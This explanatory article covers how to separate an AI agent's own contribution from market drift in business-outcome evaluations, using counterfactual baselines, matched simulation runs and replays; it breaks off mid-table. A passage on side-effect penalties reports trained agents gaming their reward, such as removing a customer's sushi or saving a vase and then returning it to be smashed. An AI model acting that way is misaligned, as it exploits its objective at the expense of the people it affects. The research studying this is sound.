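# Separating market drift from an AI agent's own contribution in outcome-based evaluation

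## Why can an agent's results improve when the agent did nothing?

Outcome-based evaluation scores an AI agent on what happens in the world, or in a simulated market, while the agent is at work. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, such as browsing websites, writing code, sending email and spending money. The evaluator gives it a shop, an app or a portfolio to run, and later records the revenue, profit, number of users or investment return as the outcome score. But shops sell more before Christmas, apps spread by word of mouth and share prices rise together, whether or not an agent is involved. To know what the agent achieved, the evaluator has to separate its contribution from market drift, which is the change that would have happened without the agent.

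In *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, AlShikh, Sayed Ali and colleagues (2025) use "outcome-based" more broadly, for any check of whether an agent reached the goal its users set, however it got there. An agent that handles 84 of 100 insurance claims correctly scores 84% on their measure of goal completion, and a booming economy doesn't change that score. Market drift affects the narrower kind of outcome score, such as sales revenue or investment returns.

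### From test scores to results

Most AI evaluations are still benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers or a grading scheme, and benchmarks become less useful over time. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score yet reached, that their scores no longer distinguish them. For each of 60 language-model benchmarks, they divided the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error, roughly the gap that noise alone would produce. They converted this ratio, R, into an index from 0 to 1, exp(−R²), which rises as the ratio shrinks. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, meaning the fifth model trailed the first by less than about 0.6 standard errors.

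The count of 29 is uncertain. Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few very large tests wouldn't dominate. When they counted every question instead, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. It still seems fairly safe to say that many popular tests no longer separate the leading models. Keeping the questions secret did not appear to help, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

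Outcomes such as a bank balance are appealing measures because they have no top score and are relevant to economic impact. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *xbench* that current benchmarks do not predict that impact. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) offer three reasons: designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead of people, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

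One response is to put a price on the tasks. Chen and colleagues collected tasks from working headhunters and advertisers, and estimate each task's value from the salary of the expert who would otherwise do it. *AlphaEval* (2026) values the work of the best agent set-up it tested at $110,000 to $165,000 of professional labor, and that of the worst at $70,000 to $105,000. Nobody paid those sums, which are based on assumptions about wages and benefits. An evaluator who distrusts the assumptions will want to see actual payments.

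Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, popularized that wish in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported his idea for a "modern Turing test" in June, ahead of his book *The Coming Wave*. The next month, in the essay *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) gave the instruction for the AI: "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting from $100,000. A person could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. The AI would do the rest, including designing products, dealing with manufacturers and running the marketing. Suleyman wanted to test what a machine could do, whereas Alan Turing's original test of 1950 was about whether a machine could pass for human in conversation.

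Market drift would barely affect the result of Suleyman's test as he framed it, because no ordinary season multiplies money by ten in a few months. Without the AI, the $100,000 would presumably have stayed close to $100,000. The tests that people have run since then involve much smaller gains and losses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and are scored on their final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,500, averaged over five runs. In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models start real businesses and compete on profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that all 15 businesses lost money over that period.

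In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent took over a live iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It brought in no new revenue, but the app went from 61 users to 66. The agent may have won those five users, but an app already on sale can also gain five users in a day by itself, and we can't tell which happened from the two user counts alone.

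Most published evaluations of agents don't measure economic results. For *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and kept 84 that proposed or applied a way of evaluating agents. Of these, 83% used technical measures such as accuracy or speed, and 30% used an economic one. They counted time savings and business indicators from simulations as economic measures, so the share that measured real revenue or profit is probably well below 30%. Only 5% tracked an agent over time, and without a record over time, evaluators can't see how a business was doing before the agent arrived.

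The percentages are rough. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers. The overall figure of 83% cannot be lower than both unless some papers belonged to neither group or the percentages were calculated from different sets of papers. The broad picture, that the field mostly measures something else, does not depend on the exact numbers.

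### One shop, two possible months

Suppose a small online shop had revenue of $90,000, $94,000 and $100,000 in the three months before an agent took it over. In the next month, the agent set prices, wrote product pages and bought advertisements, and revenue was $130,000.

The simplest calculation is a before-after comparison, which subtracts $100,000 from $130,000 and credits the agent with $30,000. The result depends on which months count as "before". Averaging all three earlier months gives a baseline of $94,667 and raises the agent's credit to $35,333. If a shop was already growing, going further back lowers the baseline and increases the improvement credited to the agent.

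The deeper fault is that the comparison leaves out what the shop would have taken in that same fourth month without the agent, for example if the owner had carried on as usual. Assuming a different alternative would change the answer. Statisticians write the month's revenue with the agent as Y(1) and the same month's revenue without it as Y(0). The agent's contribution is Y(1) − Y(0). The missing figure, Y(0), is called the counterfactual.

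Write B for revenue in the last month before the agent, $100,000. Adding and subtracting Y(0) splits the observed change into two parts:

Y(1) − B = [Y(0) − B] + [Y(1) − Y(0)]

observed change = drift + contribution

This is an identity, so it holds for any shop or agent, and for users or portfolio values as well as revenue. For the shop, it gives $30,000 = drift + contribution. That is one equation with two unknowns, so any two numbers that add up to $30,000 are equally consistent with the shop's accounts.

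| Revenue without the agent, Y(0) | Drift | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $108,000 | $8,000 | $22,000 |
| $130,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| $140,000 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |

The before-after comparison is right only in the top row, where revenue would have stayed the same without the agent. In every other row, its error equals the drift. In the third row the agent contributed nothing, yet its score rises by $30,000. In the last row the agent made revenue lower than it would otherwise have been, perhaps by discounting goods that would have sold at full price, but an evaluator who looks only at the change in revenue would conclude that it helped.

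Better bookkeeping would not provide the missing figure, because the shop's revenue is already known to the cent. Waiting another month with the agent would only add a second observed figure and a second missing one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents the problem as a table with a row for each unit, such as a patient or a shop, and a column for each of the two possible outcomes. Only half the cells can ever be filled in. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986, a phrase that *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) repeats. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) concludes that a credible and precise estimate of Y(1) − Y(0) for a single unit is impossible without further assumptions or information. Every method for removing drift works by adding one or the other.

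Jerzy Neyman used the two-column notation for randomized experiments in 1923, but according to *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008), nobody formally extended it to other kinds of data until Donald Rubin did so in 1974. Until then, researchers working without randomization wrote down only one column, the outcome they had observed. The paper attributes serious errors to that habit, including some by R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics. A leaderboard that lists agents by revenue also records only the observed outcome.

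Evaluators can easily assume a figure for what would have happened without the agent and not notice they have done so. AlShikh and colleagues propose Business Impact Efficiency, which divides business value by the agent's running cost. In their example, a healthcare agent saved $15,000 in processing costs on $300 of computing, for a score of 50. Calculating that saving requires an estimate of what processing would have cost without the agent. If claims were going to fall that month anyway, part of the $15,000 is drift.

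### What goes into the raw number

Drift has several sources, which need different remedies. Some drift is shared with other businesses, and some is momentum the business already had before the agent arrived. Chance also affects results. The agent's contribution is what remains after accounting for all three. The examples below are invented, but similar things affect real scores.

| | Revenue of a shop | Users of an app | Return on a portfolio |
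|---|---|---|---|
| Shared drift | Holiday shopping lifts sales at every gift shop | Homework apps all gain users when school starts | The whole stock market rises 8% |
| Own earlier momentum | Customers won last spring come back to reorder | Existing users keep inviting friends, as they did before | Bonds bought before the agent took over go on paying interest |
| Chance | One company happens to place a large order | A celebrity mentions the app | A holding receives a takeover bid that nobody foresaw |
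| Contribution | The agent rewrites a confusing product page and more visitors buy | The agent repairs a sign-up form that was turning people away | The agent reads a company's accounts and sells before bad news |

The shop's revenue was already growing before the agent started, by $4,000 one month and $6,000 the next. Another $6,000 increase would have brought it to $106,000 without the agent. If the monthly increase had instead grown by $2,000 again, revenue would have reached $108,000. So perhaps $6,000 to $8,000 of the $30,000 gain would have happened anyway. This is a guess based on only three months of revenue, and growth might equally have stalled.

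Sales above the trend can also have causes other than the agent. Suppose the fourth month was good for all shops of this kind and added $12,000, momentum added $6,000, and a single bulk order added $5,000. The agent's contribution is then $7,000, less than a quarter of the before-after difference. An evaluator could not have estimated the $12,000 from the shop's own history, because the good month had not happened yet. Other shops' sales might reveal it, but they are of little use for estimating the effect of this shop's returning customers. The ledger would show the bulk order, but not whether the agent's new product page had prompted it.

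Chance affects both the drift and the agent's own contribution. A chance order that would have come in without the agent is part of the drift. But agents also behave somewhat differently each time they run, so luck in an agent's choices counts as part of its contribution, and a contribution measured once may not repeat.

In the examples so far, drift made the agent look better than it was, but drift can also hide an agent's good work. Suppose the same shop is in a bad year, when customers are cutting back and monthly revenue would have fallen from $100,000 to $70,000 under its owner. The agent finds cheaper suppliers and a few new buyers, and revenue for the month is $90,000. A before-after comparison shows a $10,000 drop, even though the agent's contribution was $20,000.

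If the market falls 20% and an agent's portfolio falls 12%, the agent has lost its client money but done 8 percentage points better than the market. However, anyone who had kept 40% of the money in cash and the rest in a fund tracking the market would also have lost about 12%.

These errors matter most when someone has to choose between agents. Suppose one agent ran a shop in a boom, when revenue rose by $30,000 but would have risen by $28,000 anyway. Another ran the shop in the bad year, when revenue fell by $10,000 but would have fallen by $30,000 without the agent. The first agent's raw score is $40,000 higher, even though it contributed only $2,000 and the second contributed $20,000. An owner who hires by raw score would therefore pick the agent that contributed less.

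## What should the agent's results be compared with?

A shop's earnings "without the agent" can mean several things. The owner could have run the shop herself, hired a manager, left it alone or sold it. Each alternative has its own Y(0) and so gives its own value for the agent's contribution, which is undefined until someone specifies the alternative.

### Nine baselines for one shop

Suppose an agent takes over a shop with $100,000 in cash and stock. A year later, after all bills are paid, the total is $112,000. The table lists nine baselines, with an invented figure for what the owner would have had under each.

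| Baseline | What happens instead | Question it answers | Worth after a year | Agent's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The shop's worth stays at its first-day value | Did the shop grow? | $100,000 | +$12,000 |
| Doing nothing | Nobody orders stock, changes prices or answers customers | Was running the shop better than leaving it alone? | $75,000 | +$37,000 |
| Previous policy continued | The owner goes on deciding as she did before | Should she have handed it over? | $115,000 | −$3,000 |
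| Passive market holding | She sells up on the first day and buys a fund that tracks the stock market | Was her money better off in the shop? | $108,000 | +$4,000 |
| Simple fixed rule | A short program reorders whatever sold last week and adds 40% to the cost | Did the agent's judgment add anything to a routine? | $110,000 | +$2,000 |
| Random choices | A program picks products and prices at random, within the agent's budget and limits | Were the agent's choices better than arbitrary ones? | $90,000 | +$22,000 |
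| Human operator | A hired manager has the same budget, information and time | Would a person have done better? | $118,000 | −$6,000 |
| Another agent | A different AI agent runs the same shop | Which agent suits this shop? | $109,000 | +$3,000 |
| Best known strategy | Someone applies the most profitable method yet found | How much room is left to improve? | $140,000 | −$28,000 |

The nine figures for the value of the same year's work range from −$28,000 to +$37,000, and none is a mistake. The drift also varies, from −$25,000 if the alternative is doing nothing to +$15,000 if the owner would have carried on.

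Using the starting state as the baseline is the same as a before-after comparison, but several of the other baselines need more detail before they can be calculated. A single random run might be lucky, so the evaluator should average many, as some tests of trading agents do with randomly chosen stocks. A human-operator baseline needs to specify who the person is and what they are paid. An owner who used to work full time in the shop may consider a $3,000 loss worth it to get her year back. If the agent chose which market to enter, the evaluator has to decide whether the baseline could have entered it too.

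An agent will nearly always do worse than the best known strategy, so that baseline is more useful for measuring how far the agent falls short than for deciding whether it passes. For example, *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found that the best model in its simulated cross-border shop fell well behind strategies designed by people.

The right baseline depends on the decision. The owner should compare the agent's results with what she would otherwise have done, which is probably to keep running the business herself. A company choosing between two models needs to compare the agent with another agent. A researcher who says that a model has business judgment should show that it beats the fixed rule.

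### When the world changes by itself

AI safety researchers ran into the same problem while trying to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward that grows with the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state. They compare three baselines:

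- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing all along.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until its last step, and then done nothing for that one step.

In one of their examples, a vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent lifts it off, and a little later the vase is whole and beside the belt. In the starting-state baseline, the vase is whole but on the belt, so the agent has moved it. In the inaction baseline, the vase is broken, so the agent has saved it. In the stepwise baseline, the vase is already whole and beside the belt, so the agent's latest step has changed nothing.

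Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds and found that a poor baseline can lead an agent to behave badly. In one world, a sushi dish moved along a belt toward a customer. With the starting-state baseline and two of the three distance measures, the agent took the dish away, because otherwise the customer would eat it and the world could never return to its starting state. In another, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it was smashed. With the inaction baseline, five of eight versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. With the stepwise baseline, the agent did neither.

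The three baselines disagree just as much when an evaluator uses them to give an agent credit for business results instead of a penalty. For example, an app might have 100 subscribers and lose 10 a month because of a billing fault. An agent runs it for three months. It repairs the fault in the first month, wins 10 new subscribers in the second, and sends an irritating email in the third that drives 5 away. The app ends with 105 subscribers.

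| Baseline | Subscribers under the baseline | Agent's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | +5 |
| Inaction | 70 | +35 |
| Stepwise inaction, third month | 110 | −5 |

The starting-state figure is too low here because it ignores the 30 subscribers the app was about to lose. The stepwise figure fairly measures the effect of the email, but not the agent's overall contribution. Adding up the stepwise figures for all three months (+10, +10 and −5) gives 15, which is still short of the correct total of 35. The baseline included the repair from the second month on, so the later figures leave out the 10 subscribers it kept saving each month.

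Krakovna and colleagues handle delayed effects with inaction rollouts. They let both worlds run on with the agent idle, and compare what happens later. For the app, write V(k) for the number of subscribers at the end of the third month if the agent acts for k months and then stops. V(0) is 70, V(1) is 100, V(2) is 110 and V(3) is 105. Then

V(3) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + [V(3) − V(2)]

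35 = 30 + 10 − 5

Now the monthly credits add up to the whole contribution, and the evaluator can still see that the email was a bad idea. But the credits depend on when the counting stops. The repair was worth 10 subscribers after one month and 30 after three. *Low impact agency* (2023) raises the same difficulty for a "future inaction" baseline, in which the agent never acts again, because the window has to be long enough to include delayed effects.

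### Doing nothing can mean several things

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses a baseline to filter out events that the agent did not cause, but concedes that in many settings the right baseline may not be obvious. Inaction is sometimes a terrible baseline, even though it seems the natural choice. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably lead to a crash. Almost any driver would look good compared with that baseline. The paper also distinguishes an agent that is present but idle from one that was never deployed. In the driving example, the difference may be whether a human is still driving.

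A shop the agent leaves alone may keep selling, run out of stock or close, depending on who pays the bills and fills the orders. Three simulated businesses show how widely these outcomes can differ.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online store that holds no stock. When a customer places an order, the program automatically buys the product from a wholesaler. The store pays no rent, so one that never lists a product should keep its starting 3,000 yuan. But if an agent lists 50 products and then stops working, orders keep coming because each listing's exposure to customers fades slowly toward a tenth of its peak. By the simulator's formula, exposure is still about 46% of the peak 100 days after the decline begins.

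*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket that starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent. A shop that sold nothing would run out of money in 50 days. If it closed after ten consecutive days of negative funds, the rule that ends the paper's scripted-policy run, it would close on about day 60, roughly 6,000 in debt. This is an estimate, because the paper does not report a do-nothing run. GPT-5.5, the model with the highest final net worth, finished the 180 days with 24,351, which is 5,649 less than it started with but about 30,000 more than the idle shop. Grok-4.3 and GLM-5.1 lasted 58 and 60 days in their longest runs, about as long as the idle shop.

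*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a vending-machine business that the program shuts down after 20 days without a successful order. An idle operator would sell at most the stock already in the machine, and the business would close within three weeks.

Doing better than inaction is therefore much harder for an agent running an established online store than for one running a supermarket with rent to pay. The comparison means little unless the evaluator states when the inaction begins, what continues automatically and what would close the business.

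### Scripts and people as baselines

A scripted policy, a program that follows fixed instructions without a language model, avoids much of this ambiguity because anyone can read the script and run it again.

The script in *MerchantBench* checks the store every day. It removes any product that has gone seven days without a sale, or whose supplier has changed its price, withdrawn it or delayed shipping. It replaces them with products that match keywords in the daily market report. Shi and colleagues also recruited three people who had never run an online shop. Each ran the store once, completing the simulated year in five days. The eight models each ran it three times in each of two set-ups: ReAct, a bare loop for calling the store's tools, and Hermes, which adds memory, planning and code execution. Every operator started with 3,000 yuan.

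| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Against the starting state | Against the script | Against the novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three novices, average | 217,610 | +214,610 | +193,130 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59,460 | +56,460 | +34,980 | −158,150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct | 40,890 | +37,890 | +16,410 | −176,720 |
| Script | 24,480 | +21,480 | 0 | −193,130 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with ReAct | 20,660 | +17,660 | −3,820 | −196,950 |
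| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ReAct | 6,560 | +3,560 | −17,920 | −211,050 |

All 16 combinations of model and set-up made money on average. Ten of them beat the script, and none beat the novices. The script multiplied its money by eight, so almost anyone can make money in this market by keeping products that sell in stock. An agent that turned 3,000 yuan into 24,000 would look skilled, but it would have done no better than a few lines of code.

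Some of the margins over the script are small or uncertain. Two of the ten agents that beat it did so by less than 600 yuan. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes won by far more, but its three runs varied so much that its lead is less than two standard errors. The novices' lead over the agents is much harder to attribute to chance, although there were only three novices. Greater activity doesn't fully explain their lead either. The novices used the store's tools about 8,300 times each, compared with about 7,300 for GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct, but ended with five times as much money.

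Shi and colleagues also built a baseline from each agent's own behavior. They calculated how well an agent would have matched demand if it had offered its overall product mix for the year in every month. Against this baseline, an agent that moved into heaters for winter and fans for summer scores above zero, and one that never changed its range scores zero. This comparison isolates the skill of following the seasons, but it can't show whether the products were good, because the baseline contains the same ones.

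In the vending business, Cheng and colleagues ran three scripts. The fixed script restocks a small set of products. The conservative script follows hand-written operating rules. The calibrated script uses a stronger routine, developed from records of earlier simulator runs. They tested the scripts and the models in an ordinary year and in a year with incidents such as refunds, phishing and machine faults. The figures below are average profits over five runs.

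| Operator | Ordinary year | Year with incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +$5,530 | +$2,433 |
| GPT-5.4 | +$2,643 | +$338 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +$1,972 | +$747 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | +$495 | −$499 |
| Calibrated script | +$1,365 | +$468 |
| Conservative script | +$18 | −$26 |
| Fixed script | −$257 | −$87 |

In the year with incidents, GPT-5.4's contribution was +$425 against the fixed script, +$364 against the conservative one and −$130 against the calibrated one. The last difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's average profit runs from −$48 to +$724. Of the ten models Cheng and colleagues tested with incidents, five beat all three scripts, and four lost more money than even the fixed script did.

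The scripts' scores are hard to interpret because some runs ended early. The fixed script's runs with incidents ended after 50 days for lack of orders, which left less time to lose money and made the script appear to cope better with incidents than without them. The calibrated script also stopped early, after 101 days on average in the ordinary year. If it had kept earning at the same daily rate until December, it would have made about $4,900, well ahead of GPT-5.4, though it might not have kept up that rate. Still, because a rule of the simulation cut its runs short, the script is a weaker baseline than its routine could have provided.

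### Weak baselines and brackets

One objection to such comparisons is that evaluators can make any agent look good by choosing a weak baseline. *MerchantBench* supports this objection, since it reports 16 successes against the starting state, ten against the script, and none against the novices. A developer who reported only asset growth could truthfully claim all 16 successes.

The objection applies to judging whether an agent's contribution is positive and how large it is, but not to ranking agents that all faced the same conditions, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the order unchanged. Only agents that worked in different markets, like the earlier shops in a boom and a bad year, need separate baselines.

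Comparing the agent with the strongest available baseline also has limits. The scripted policy in *RetailBench* finished with 131,510, over five times as much as GPT-5.5. But Zhang and colleagues tuned the policy's settings in the same simulated shop, and it reads the suppliers' true quality scores, which the models never see. Some of the gap therefore comes from information the models didn't have.

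A better reply is to report a weak baseline and a strong one together, so that they bracket the claim. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, do this for agents that order stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Their lower baseline is a textbook formula that each week tops up the goods in stock and on order to about 93 units, and ignores all news of port delays or failing suppliers. Their upper baseline is a program that sees the same weekly reports as the agent, uses them to calculate the probability of each kind of trouble, and picks the cheapest response. An agent's skill score is

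skill = (formula's cost − agent's cost) / (formula's cost − upper baseline's cost)

so 0 means no better than the formula and 1 means as good as the upper baseline. In one simulated half-year, the formula cost $9,101, the upper baseline $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model saved $562 of a possible $2,169, for a score of 0.26.

Over 49 such half-years, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.49, Grok 4.5 averaged −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged −0.23. On average, an importer would have done better with the formula than with either of the last two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the formula's cost in 28 of all 50 half-years, but its bad runs were bad enough to make its average negative. Comparing the models with only the upper baseline would have shown that all four fell short of it, but not that two of them were worse than the formula and so not worth using for this job.

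The bracket has two weaknesses. The upper baseline knows the true odds of every kind of trouble, while the models get only a description in words, so a model would need more than good judgment to score 1. Deb and Krishnan also discarded half-years in which the two baselines cost nearly the same, so the scores cover only conditions where careful ordering saves money. In a quieter market, the formula might be enough.

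Brackets also work only if the evaluator picks the baselines before seeing the results. The agent in the invented shop beat six of its nine baselines. An evaluator who chose baselines afterwards could report that it outperformed the stock market, a standard reordering rule and a rival AI, and never mention that the owner would have made $3,000 more by herself.

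## What can be learned by running the same market again?

A real shop can only go through a month once, so an evaluator who runs the agent that month can't observe the baseline's result. In a simulated market, the evaluator can run the same month once with the agent and once with the baseline, and measure Y(0) directly.

### Subtracting two runs of one world

A simulated market draws its random elements, such as how many customers arrive, when a supplier fails and what rivals charge, from a random-number generator. The generator produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Two runs with the same seed can therefore have the same demand, shocks and competitors, and differ only in who runs the shop.

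Suppose an evaluator runs an agent and a fixed rule in four such worlds, each with its own seed.

| World | Revenue with the agent | Revenue with the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $86,000 | $80,000 | +$6,000 |
| 2 | $128,000 | $124,000 | +$4,000 |
| 3 | $101,000 | $97,000 | +$4,000 |
| 4 | $125,000 | $119,000 | +$6,000 |
| Average | $110,000 | $105,000 | +$5,000 |

The agent beats the rule in every world, but results vary far more between worlds than between the agent and the rule. An evaluator who ran the agent only in worlds 1 and 3 and the rule only in worlds 2 and 4 would find the agent $28,000 behind.

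Write A for the outcome with the agent and B for the outcome with the baseline in the same world. Over M worlds, the paired estimate of the contribution is the average difference:

estimate = [(A₁ − B₁) + (A₂ − B₂) + … + (A_M − B_M)] / M

The variance of a single difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two outcomes rise and fall together. In the table, with revenue in thousands of dollars, Var(A) is 402, Var(B) is 415.3 and the covariance is 408, so the variance of the difference is 402 + 415.3 − 2 × 408 = 1.3. If the agent and the rule had run in separate worlds, the covariance would be zero and the variance of the difference would be 817.3. The standard error of the average over four comparisons would then be about $14,300 instead of $600.

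Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the same formula for simulated epidemics. The invented shop exaggerates the benefit, but the technique can still greatly reduce the number of runs needed in practice. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024), some health simulations needed less than a tenth as many runs for the same precision. However, if an agent does best in the worlds where the baseline does worst, the covariance is negative, and pairing makes the differences vary more than they would with separate worlds.

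Matched runs can change how an agent is judged. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models run competing companies for 500 simulated days, then replaced one model at a time with a fixed rule, keeping the company, the seed and the seven rivals the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost $114,500 on average over all its runs and the rule lost only $47,300, but these averages mix markets with different rivals. In the matched comparison, the model finished $13,620 ahead of the rule. Three seeds are too few to settle which is better, but only the matched figure compares them in the same position. That figure also includes the rivals' reactions, because the rivals adapt to whichever one runs the company.

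*CrashGym* (2026) applies the idea to single decisions during a simulated market crash. After the agent commits to an action, the program carries out both possible actions and measures the agent's regret, the gap between the result of its choice and the better of the two results. When the model Luna could first try interventions in a practice market, its average regret fell by 5.092 units across 24 new worlds.

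### One world, 150 runs

The most thorough published use of a repeated market is *Business Arena*, a cross-border shop simulator that Pan and colleagues built from Alibaba.com listings. Each of 15 models ran the shop ten times, starting with $80,000. A run compresses a year of festivals and seasons into 30 simulated days. The agent buys from suppliers, sets prices, applies for permits and answers buyers, while 60 scripted sellers compete with it. All 150 runs used the same world seed.

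Average final worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 51% of the runs lost money. Only four models kept their starting capital in all ten runs. The best strategy written by human experts finished with $436,195.

The table adds an idle shop, which Pan and colleagues do not report. Under their cost rules, a shop that never bought stock would pay $200 a day in overhead and finish with $74,000.

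| Model | Average final worth | Standard deviation over ten runs | Runs that kept $80,000 | Against an idle shop | Against the best expert strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 9 | +$114,488 | −$247,707 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 10 | +$94,867 | −$267,328 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | 10 | +$90,204 | −$271,991 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 10 | +$43,481 | −$318,714 |
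| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 4 | +$19,946 | −$342,249 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $52,533 | $27,568 | 1 | −$21,467 | −$383,662 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | $27,897 | 0 | −$53,144 | −$415,339 |

Six of the 15 models did worse on average than the idle shop would have. MiniMax M2.5 paid an average of $51,750 in fines for trading without permits, which accounts for most of its losses.

The best expert strategy keeps updating its estimates of demand and reinvests the money from each sale. It bought 52 different products, while Gemini 3.1 Pro bought seven and GPT-5.6 Sol eight. It used only information that the models could also get, but the team that wrote it also built the simulator, so they presumably understood the market better than a newcomer could. Five other expert strategies finished with between $127,000 and $260,000, so more than one way of trading can do well in this market.

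To find out how far the scores depend on luck, Pan and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. For a single run it was 0.626. Averaging k runs shrinks the luck, and raises the ICC to

ICC(k) = k × 0.626 / [1 + (k − 1) × 0.626]

which gives 0.893 for five runs and 0.944 for ten. When they split each model's runs into two random halves, the same three models led in both halves 98.7% of the time.

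Some places in the ranking are uncertain despite the ICC of 0.944, which is high partly because the best and worst models are so far apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.6 Sol by $19,621, but the standard error of that gap is about $25,800, so another ten runs of each could easily reverse the order.

The ICC also applies only to this one world. If the seed includes a steep rise in US tariffs, an agent that prefers European buyers will benefit in all ten runs, and repeating the runs can't reveal that it was lucky. Pan and colleagues accept that performance in other worlds is a separate question. The same 150 runs could have covered ten worlds, with one run per model in each. We would have learned less about this market but more about how the models would do in others. Deb and Krishnan's inventory test is stronger in this respect because it uses 50 simulated half-years.

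### Which decision earned the money?

A final score of $126,000 doesn't show which of an agent's decisions helped. Pan and colleagues therefore trace each gain or loss through the shop's records to the actions behind it. After a tariff change, Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate, adjusted its prices and later reopened its US route on terms that made the buyer pay the tariff. The order linked to those steps contributed $2,136.48. MiniMax M2.5 reopened the route without checking the new rate and lost $34.15 on the linked order.

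Such a trace is good for finding prices that don't cover costs, but it measures the profit on an order, which may differ from the profit the decision added. Suppose an agent cuts the price of a lamp from $40 to $35. Each lamp costs the shop $25 and 40 sell, so the trace attributes $400 of profit to the price cut. If the evaluator runs the same days again without the cut and 30 lamps sell at $40, the profit is $450. The cut lowered the shop's profit by $50, although every sale linked to it was profitable.

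Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, make the general point that records of an agent's behavior can suggest which decisions matter, but cannot by themselves identify the effect of changing them. They define the effect of intervening in one decision as

E[Y with the intervention − Y without it | the same history]

where Y is the final outcome and the same policy governs any later interventions in both cases. The agent may still respond differently afterwards, and the effect includes those responses. In the lamp example, the higher price might also leave stock for a later buyer.

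The simulator can make this comparison through a procedure that Pan and colleagues call save, fork and load. It has three steps:

1. Save the state of the market, the agent's files and the exact messages that the model can see.
2. Copy that saved state into two or more branches.
3. Load each branch and continue it with a different action, model or fixed policy.

Everything before the branching point is identical, so an earlier lucky order can't explain a difference between the branches. But language models can respond differently even to identical messages, so each branch needs several continuations.

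The evaluator also has to let the branches run for long enough. In one experiment with Qwen 3.8 Max Preview, Pan and colleagues repeatedly made three copies of each surviving shop and kept the best two overall. Choosing the survivors every five days led to a final worth of $108,878. Choosing them every day led to $93,111, about the same as the best of six ordinary runs ($93,268). Each method used 180 simulated days in total. Each search was run only once, so luck may explain some of the gap. But goods bought today may sell a week later, so a comparison after one day misses most of the purchase's value.

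Replays can test whole habits as well as single actions. Pan and colleagues took scripted shops, changed one habit at a time and compared the versions on matched seeds. These are average final worths, over ten seeds:

| Habit | Sensible version | Neglect | Misuse |
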